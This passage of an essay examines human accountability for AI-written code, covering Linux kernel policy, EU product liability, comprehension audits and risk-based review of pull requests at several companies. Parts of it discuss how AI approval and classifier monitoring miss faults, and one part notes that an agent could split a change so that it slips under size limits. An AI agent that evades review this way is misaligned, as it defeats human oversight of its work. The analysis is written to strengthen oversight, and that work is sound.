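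The accompanying *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the Linux kernel documentation, go further and expect contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers can ask for a more detailed explanation until they are sure the contributor fully understands how the code works, and can reject the change without a detailed review if the contributor can't defend it. This closely matches Bovens's definition, with the contributor as the actor, the maintainer as the forum, and rejection as the consequence.

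The rules don't distinguish between architecture and implementation. They exempt trivial work such as fixing spelling, renaming variables and reformatting, but they list a chatbot writing a new function to sort list entries as an example of work that isn't exempt. A sorting function was the safest thing to delegate in the shop's refund feature, but a kernel contributor still has to understand it. That requirement is reasonable for the kernel, since almost everything on a computer depends on it and the maintainers often don't know the contributor, but it would be excessive for the wording of a refund email.

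In September 2026, the Linux kernel's policy still told contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag, as an earlier version of the kernel documentation shows. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported the end of that requirement in October. According to a passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a change, but in the covering message instead of the permanent log.

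LPAR, a personal blog, objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code is the reason. This is a fair objection, and the difficulty of tracing causes will make research harder. But it has little bearing on accountability, because the person who signed still has to understand and defend the code, as they did before the change.

By contrast, under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a manufacturer has to compensate the victim if a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective when it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Suppose a heating app overheats a boiler and sets fire to a kitchen. The family can claim whether the cause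 was the overall design or one wrong number in a single function, and the manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that an agent wrote the function and nobody read it.

So the directive, like the kernel's rules, doesn't distinguish architecture from implementation, but for the opposite reason. The kernel's contributors have to understand both, whereas a manufacturer can be liable even if nobody there understood either. The directive also makes the manufacturer liable rather than the employee who clicked "approve", which avoids one way of creating a moral crumple zone.

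Even if the shop were in the EU, the double refund would probably fall outside the directive, because it covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. Showing one customer another's refund wouldn't by itself be enough for a claim under the directive, although data protection law would apply. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who contributes to Linux is not liable under it, but a company that sells a product containing Linux may be.

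### Examining people on what they built

The kernel's maintainers can ask whether a contributor understands a change, but they have to decide when to ask and how hard to press. Bodkin and colleagues propose checking understanding systematically in companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, which may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests, and study it themselves. Then, at short notice, they call in the people responsible for an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Those being examined may use AI tools to find and display the code, but not to analyse it or answer for them.

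To pass, the team needs a deep understanding of the architecture, how the implementation behaves, and the process that led to both. For the implementation, they must be able to explain unusual cases and ways the code can fail, and defend the tests. They need only be familiar with the results of their experiments, and don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since nobody fully can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its people can show they understand it.

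The paper includes an invented example of a team that passes on architecture but fails on implementation. Its software runs experiments, gives each one a combined score, and automatically sends the best model to other teams. The lead describes all this well and justifies the combined score. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the code fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run can beat a finished one, and nobody present knows whether this has ever happened.

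The example is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how common such gaps are, but it shows what the fifth premise leaves out. Colleagues had reviewed every pull request in the story, and the lead understood the system correctly except at the point where it could do harm. The equivalent for the shop is a short conversation with two questions. The first is what happens if the payment company doesn't reply, and the answer is that the code tries again. The second is what stops the code from paying twice, and the architect in the opening example would have failed on that one.

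A person can be answerable for a decision without having been right. In another invented case, a benchmark score swung by six points, and an engineer reran the test, got a normal result, and released the report without finding the cause. Part of the engineer's reasoning was wrong, but they can tell the auditors what they didn't know, which explanations they had considered, and why they went ahead. The auditors therefore treat the decision as an error of judgement and recommend better practice.

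The standard also applies to the team as a whole, so at least one person on it must be able to answer each important question. An architect could therefore know nothing about the retry loop as long as a colleague understood it. Companies have always divided understanding this way. The audit catches cases where an agent did work that a colleague used to do and nobody on the team understands it.

Audits take considerable time. Bodkin and colleagues plan a pilot of 22, which would take two auditors about three months, or some 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's time. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the auditors' training or the work of giving them access. They chose 22 because, if a tenth of all contributions would fail, the chance that 22 random ones all pass is 0.9²², or about 10%, which gives the auditors a 90% chance of finding at least one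 failure. If only a twentieth would fail, they would need 45 audits for the same chance.

Finding one failure warns a company that people are losing track of their work, but doesn't locate the other failures. For a company training powerful AI systems, that warning is well worth 1,150 hours. A shop would do better with a shorter version, such as half an hour of questions about the payment code before each major release. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI developers and leave wider use to further research.

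Nobody has run the pilot yet, and it might not settle much. The researchers acknowledge that finding no gaps would mean either that the staff understood their work or that the examination was too easy.

They also consider whether audits would create scapegoats. They answer that the people examined are supposed to understand and control what they build, that the organisation bears the consequences, and that companies must not punish individuals for a poor answer. This is mostly convincing for people who chose how to build something. It is less convincing for a reviewer who has four and a half minutes per change, and a manager may find it hard to forget whose answer delayed the release.

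### Whether accountability makes people check more

One argument for audits is that people who expect questions will prepare for them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, which found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them. They also showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. Checking could improve a lot, since nearly three-quarters of people in a Wharton study described by Osmani accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong.

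However, being told that you are accountable is different from feeling accountable. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that making pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got better results by making people accountable specifically for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

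In these tests, people monitored instruments, and checking meant looking at another display. Checking a pull request takes much longer, and accountability doesn't give an overloaded reviewer more time. What people are accountable for probably also matters. Developers who answer for the number of changes they merge have a reason to read less, but a developer who must explain next month how refunds behave has a reason to read the retry loop. If the shop wants more than a signature from its approver, it could start by occasionally asking them what happens when a reply goes missing.

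## Review rules that follow the line

An approver with four and a half minutes for each change can't properly answer for any of them. Unless a company hires more reviewers or merges less code, it has to give some changes far more time than others, and it needs a rule for choosing those changes before anyone has read them closely. The rule can depend on what a change affects, such as stored data or other companies' programs, or on who wrote it.

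### From design record to spot check

If the shop sorted its changes by what they affect, the refund feature would start with a design record of a page or less, which a person approves before an agent writes the code customers will use. The record contains the decisions other parts of the shop will depend on and leaves out the local steps. For refunds, it might specify that the shop stores each refund separately with an amount, a date and a reason, that only the payments module contacts the payment company, and that every request carries a reference number. It should also include the options the team rejected, such as subtracting refunds from the order total, and the reasons. The team can still try several prototypes first.

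*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026), from the web-hosting company Vercel, gives a good reason for making this a separate step. It distinguishes "alignment", agreeing on what to build and how, from "verification", confirming that it works. A pull request mixes the two. When a reviewer opens one, the agent has already settled the design, and objecting to it means asking a colleague to start again.

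Reviewers can also compare the finished change with the record. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that, after agents have run the same review passes on every pull request, people check whether the change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable. The OpenAI team that Lopopolo described keeps its plans for complex work, with a log of progress and decisions, in the codebase so that agents can find them in later sessions.

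When the pull request arrives, a program checks whether it touches anything that has a named owner:

| What the change affects | How a program can tell | What the owner might ask about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | A file that defines or converts tables has changed | Will the shop know next year why it refunded somebody? |
| Access rights | Code that handles logins or permissions has changed | Can every support worker issue a refund, or only see one? |
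| Public interfaces | The definition of what other programs can request has changed | Will suppliers' programs still read the amounts correctly? |
| Outside dependencies | The list of outside libraries has changed | Can one module contain this library, so that the shop can replace it later? |

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documents a tool for rules of this kind. The team writes a policy file in which each rule specifies paths in the codebase and how many people must approve changes to them. If several rules match a change, the strictest applies. A rule can also have conditions, such as the number of lines changed, who opened the pull request, or a model's assessment of the change's risk. The tool reads the policy from the codebase's default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it. The tool is part of Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*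 (Smith, 2026) dates that product's beta to late November 2026.

Such a policy can look stricter than it is. The author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may be met without anyone else looking at the change. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the team makes a passing review a condition of approval. For its refund tables, the shop would want a rule that requires someone other than the author.

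Path rules fail when code is in the wrong place, but a machine can enforce some architectural rules everywhere. In the OpenAI product, each business area has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Shared services such as logins enter through a single interface. Custom checkers, which the agents also wrote, block any other dependency. Lopopolo says the team put repair instructions in the error messages, so an agent that breaks a rule immediately reads how to fix it. Companies usually postpone an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but Lopopolo considers it an early requirement when agents write the code.

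A check like this would have rejected the shop's first direct call to the payment company from outside the payments module and shown the agent an instruction to add partial refunds to that module. If the shop's older code already breaks the rule, the checker can record the existing violations and block only new ones. It still wouldn't detect a missing reference number.

The remaining changes merge after automated tests and AI review, and people read a sample of them. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, according to Clinton. This makes spot checks more useful because reviewers can check why a change was approved as well as the code itself. If the log describes a change as "wording only" but the diff contains a database query, the change was sorted wrongly, even if the query is fine.

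### Dividing 20 hours of review

Suppose the shop's developers merge 100 changes a week, 15 of them architectural, and have 20 hours for review. If they treat every change alike, each gets 12 minutes. If they sort the changes, they can spend an hour on each of the 15 and half an hour on each of 10 others chosen at random, leaving the remaining 75 unread.

Each architectural change now gets five times as much review time, provided it is sorted correctly. If three of the 15 are put in the wrong group, the sample covers 10 of the 88 changes in that group, and on average about 2.7 of the three go unread. The 12 correctly sorted changes take only 12 hours to review, and spending the other three hours on six more spot checks lowers that average to about 2.5. Under equal review, someone would have spent 12 minutes on each of the three.

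Sampling is much better at exposing a bad rule than at catching a particular change. In a given week, there is a 69% chance that the sample misses all three. If the same mistake recurs each week, the chance that four weeks of samples miss every case falls to 23%. Once a reader finds one, the team can correct the rule and search for older changes that got through in the same way. This works only if the reader checks whether the change belonged in the group.

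A sample weighted toward changes that touch more than one module catches more of the missorted ones. Suppose 20 of the 88 changes touch more than one module, and the three missorted ones are among them. If the developers read 8 of those 20 and 2 of the other 68, an average of 1.8 missorted changes go unread instead of 2.7.

The retry loop and the cache key normally count as implementation, so even with better sorting by reach, they would be among the 85 other changes, with about a 12% chance of a human reader. The shop can fix this by treating possible harm as a second reason for review. If five of the 85 changes move money or display private data, reading each for half an hour takes 2.5 hours and leaves time for five random checks. The smaller random sample makes missorting harder to notice, but a double refund costs the shop money immediately.

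### How existing schemes sort changes

Several companies have described how they sort changes, and most sort by possible harm more than by reach. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the approach of the team that makes Anthropic's coding agent. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes automatic approval at a company that sells customer-service software. Gergely's *The Pulse* mentions Uber's "risk profiles", which estimate the impact of a change. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three tiers of oversight for regulated businesses such as banks.

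| Scheme | What decides the amount of review | Most review | Least review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team | Protected paths and a classifier's estimate of risk | Two people approve | No person approves |
| Vercel | A classifier, protected paths, and whether 100 or more files changed | A person approves | An agent approves |
| Intercom | Size, complexity and breadth, and what the reviewing agents find | The author splits the change or a person reviews it | An agent approves |
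| Uber | Estimated impact | Reviewers see a prompt to take extra care | No extra prompt |
| Kang's proposal | Regulated function, closeness to customers, reversibility and sensitivity of data | A person approves the approach and later the release | Automatic release with monitoring |

Uber's scheme is the least strict, because it flags risky changes without deciding who must approve them. That makes a wrong risk estimate less dangerous, but the scheme doesn't save anyone time. Gergely reports no results for it.

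The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents. Some paths always need a person. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the scheme, notes that these include billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control automated checks, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The shop's refund code would presumably belong with billing.

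The team needed more than six months to get this far. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that people reviewed everything at first. They stopped reading changes to a particular file once automated review was catching all the issues in it. Named owners still read every change to the core of the product, while the outer layers get only automated review. This resembles Schluntz's advice about leaf modules, except that the team measured the automated reviewer before relying on it. After an incident, the team adds the change that caused it to a set of test cases, and a new version of the reviewer must not do worse on them.

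Kang's proposal comes closest to sorting by reach and is the only one of the five to require approval before coding. The top tier covers functions for which a regulator requires human oversight, such as the approval of withdrawals and transfers under the Bank of Thailand's rules. A change also goes to the top tier if it is one step away from such a function in the map of code dependencies, and to the middle tier if it is further away. In the middle tier, an agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves the release.

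Kang says that uncertain cases should always get more oversight, but the published procedure doesn't always do this. It puts any other change that directly affects customers in the middle tier and stops there, before checking how certain the classification is or whether regulated code is nearby. A change to a banking app could therefore get less review than an internal tool that is equally close to the credit-approval code. Making those two checks earlier would fix the problem. Kang also estimates that the scheme would preserve about 91% of agents' coding speed. Nobody has used the scheme yet, so this estimate is based on assumed figures, such as 70% of tasks needing no human involvement.

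### What the results show

The most useful published numbers come from Vercel, which used to require a person to approve every pull request in its largest codebase. More than half of those approvals came without a comment. Vercel then let an agent approve pull requests that a classifier had labelled low-risk. Developers reverted none of the 671 that skipped human review and two of the 513 low-risk pull requests that a person reviewed anyway.

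Reviewing those changes evidently caught very little. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because developers could ask for a review and would be more likely to do so when they had doubts about a change, so the 671 were probably safer to begin with. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports a similar result from Customer.io, where 500 AI-approved changes caused no production incidents and the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

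Intercom approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. It started with a pilot of just over 100, none of which developers reverted. That is weak evidence that the process is safe, because Intercom says developers revert only 0.53% of its AI-written backend changes. At that rate, 100 changes would produce no reverts about 59% of the time. Over four weeks since the pilot, Intercom released 497 more changes that AI both wrote and approved, but it has not published a revert rate for them.

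Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This is encouraging, but the figures cover a whole programme to double the company's productivity, and people still approved about four-fifths of the changes. At most, the figures show that automatic approval at this scale is compatible with less downtime.

The Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If those changes had been exactly double and 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more pull requests in total. The team also releases features behind switches, so it can turn off a faulty one without reverting the code. Slow or hidden faults rarely lead to reverts, so a team that cuts human review until reverts rise may cut too much.

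The better test of sorting is whether reviewers use the time it saves to read risky changes more carefully. At Vercel, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns about 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. Phamous and colleagues conclude that review became more thorough. The rise in security concerns supports this, although the agent's posted explanation of each risk may have prompted some of them. However, reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes both before and after sorting was introduced, which suggests that some don't read closely even when they have time.

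One release during the trial caused an incident. It changed how the site redirected visitors. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, so it went to a human reviewer as intended, but the reviewer missed the fault and approved it.

### Rules that depend on the author

A company could instead require a senior developer to approve anything an AI helped to write. Once agents write most of the code, this rule exempts few changes, though it is easy to explain and may seem sensible after an accident. More than 93% of pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases are agent-driven. At the same share, the shop would spread its 20 hours over 93 changes at about 13 minutes each, only a minute more than under equal review. The senior developer would spend as long on the wording of an email as on a new database table, and would give no extra attention to a table that a colleague had designed by hand.

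The rule is also hard to enforce, because many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request and a developer can avoid the wait by not mentioning the agent.

Intercom's lower revert rate for AI-written code doesn't mean that a person's spelling correction needs more review than an agent's payment code. Developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom treats this as evidence for its automatic approval, but the figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by how they were approved. When agents write almost everything, people may be left with the most difficult changes, which would fail more often whoever wrote them.

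The author matters more when the team doesn't know them. Vercel's classifier labels changes from first-time contributors, but the system never approves those changes automatically. This is reasonable, because a stranger has more opportunity to submit something malicious and less reason to care about the consequences. An inexperienced colleague may also need a second reader. In both cases, the extra review should add to what the change itself requires. The owner of the refund tables should still review changes to them, even when the team trusts the author.

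### Missorted changes

A classifier can put a change in the wrong group with complete confidence. Vercel's labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of those affecting security as high-risk. At the 7% miss rate for data integrity, the shop would misplace about one of its 15 architectural changes each week, not three. That estimate is probably too low, because Vercel didn't design its categories to find architectural changes. They count refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, as low-risk. That is usually true for customers, but refactoring can move the boundaries between modules, which the owner of an architecture would want to see.

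The classifier must quote evidence from the diff before it gives a label, and it defaults to low risk if it finds none. This requirement should stop it from relying on a misleading title, but it helps less when the fault is an omission, such as a cache key that lacks the customer's identity. Vercel also uses two fixed rules, so a change to a protected path goes to a person whatever label the classifier gives it. The shop could protect its customer pages in the same way.

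A trial period helps find mistakes before they matter. Vercel's classifier labelled changes for about three weeks without affecting anything, while the team compared its labels with their own judgement. Developers could then see and dispute the labels, and the agent started approving changes only after that. Clinton describes similar caution at Anthropic, where a person must approve a new AI reviewer's comments until people trust it. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past it.

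Developers' complaints will tend to get overly cautious labels fixed but miss overly lenient ones. A developer whose change waits two days because of a "high-risk" label has a good reason to click Vercel's "Incorrect?" link, while one whose risky change merges within half an hour has no such reason and may not notice the label. Randomly sampling the low-risk group is the main protection against missing these lenient labels, and a team should keep doing it even if the first few months of samples show no errors.

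Someone also has to control changes to the sorting rules. According to Stark, the head of product design and engineering at the software company Ona must approve any change to the sorting criteria or the reviewing agent's prompt, and the company treats switching to a different AI model as a policy change. This is sensible because a new model may sort the same change differently. The shop should treat its list of protected paths as architecture too, because one edit can exempt hundreds of later changes from the owner's review.

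Even when code is sorted correctly by risk, the low-risk group still depends on AI review, whose reliability varies. Every reviewing agent in Anthropic's account is Claude, and paddo objects to this. Claude passed paddo's own code, but other models then found bugs in it, including a refund counted twice after a timeout.

### Gradual drift and split changes

Sorting changes one at a time can miss structural decline that builds up over fifty changes. Lopopolo found that agents copied the patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones. At first, the OpenAI team spent every Friday cleaning up by hand. It then wrote down a few firm principles, such as preferring shared packages to hand-written helper functions, and set agents to search regularly for code that broke them. The agents propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

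This could help with the problem that import checks miss. An agent searching for repeated business rules might find the 30-day refund limit in two modules and propose moving it into one shared function. Such repairs need care because the duplication may be deliberate, and approving dozens of one-minute repairs can lead to habituation. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

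People can look for drift directly by comparing the system with its design records every month. A program can draw the current dependencies between modules and highlight the new ones. If three more modules now contact the payment company, the owner will see three new arrows, even if no single change looked important. An hour a month seems reasonable for this check, which doesn't depend on having sorted each change correctly.

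Authors can also avoid size limits by splitting a change. Vercel sends any pull request with 100 or more files to a person, but an agent could submit 60 files today and 60 tomorrow. Intercom's agent refuses to approve large changes and tells authors to break them up, which is mostly good because small changes are easier to understand and undo. But splitting a change can hide a decision. Suppose one pull request adds a function that calculates refunds for the order page, the next uses it in an email, and a third uses it in the accounts. Each is small and touches no protected file, so three parts of the shop can end up depending on a function that no person has read.

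To deal with this, the shop can group pull requests that come from the same request or design record, add up their sizes over, say, two weeks, and give the whole group the strictest treatment that any piece requires. It could also sample requests instead of single pull requests, so that a reader sees the three changes together. This is less of a problem for path rules, because a change to the refund tables goes to their owner whether it arrives alone or among 99 other files.

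### Keeping reviewers attentive

Sorting should make habituation less likely because each reviewer approves fewer changes, but the steady rate of rubber-stamping at Vercel suggests that sorting can't prevent it.

One remedy is for a second qualified developer to take over the payment reviews every other month. They would come to the code with fewer expectations, and if either developer left, the other would still know the code. But someone who knows the module less well will miss things that its usual owner would notice. The shop could keep the owner responsible for design records and rotate only the code reviews.

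A long run of approvals is also a good reason to have somebody else reread several of the changes, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If one in ten changes to the payments module needs a correction, an attentive reviewer would approve 44 in a row only about 1% of the time. If only one in fifty needs a correction, the same run would happen about 41% of the time.

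Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change something. Both can show a team where to look, but they make poor targets, because a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the page open without reading it. Kang's rule for moving a type of change to a lighter tier has a similar weakness. It requires at least 20 clean deployments in a row, a rejection rate below 5%, and the compliance team's agreement. A reviewer who approves everything would meet the rejection limit, and if one deployment in twenty were faulty, there would still be a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. The shop should have someone reread a sample of those changes before it relaxes a rule on this basis.

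The most direct way to check a reviewer is to submit a known fault, as Anthropic's security team does with its AI reviewers. With the developers' agreement, the shop could occasionally submit a change that removes the reference number from refund requests, and block it from merging. An owner who approves the change may need to review fewer changes or spend a few months away from the payment code.
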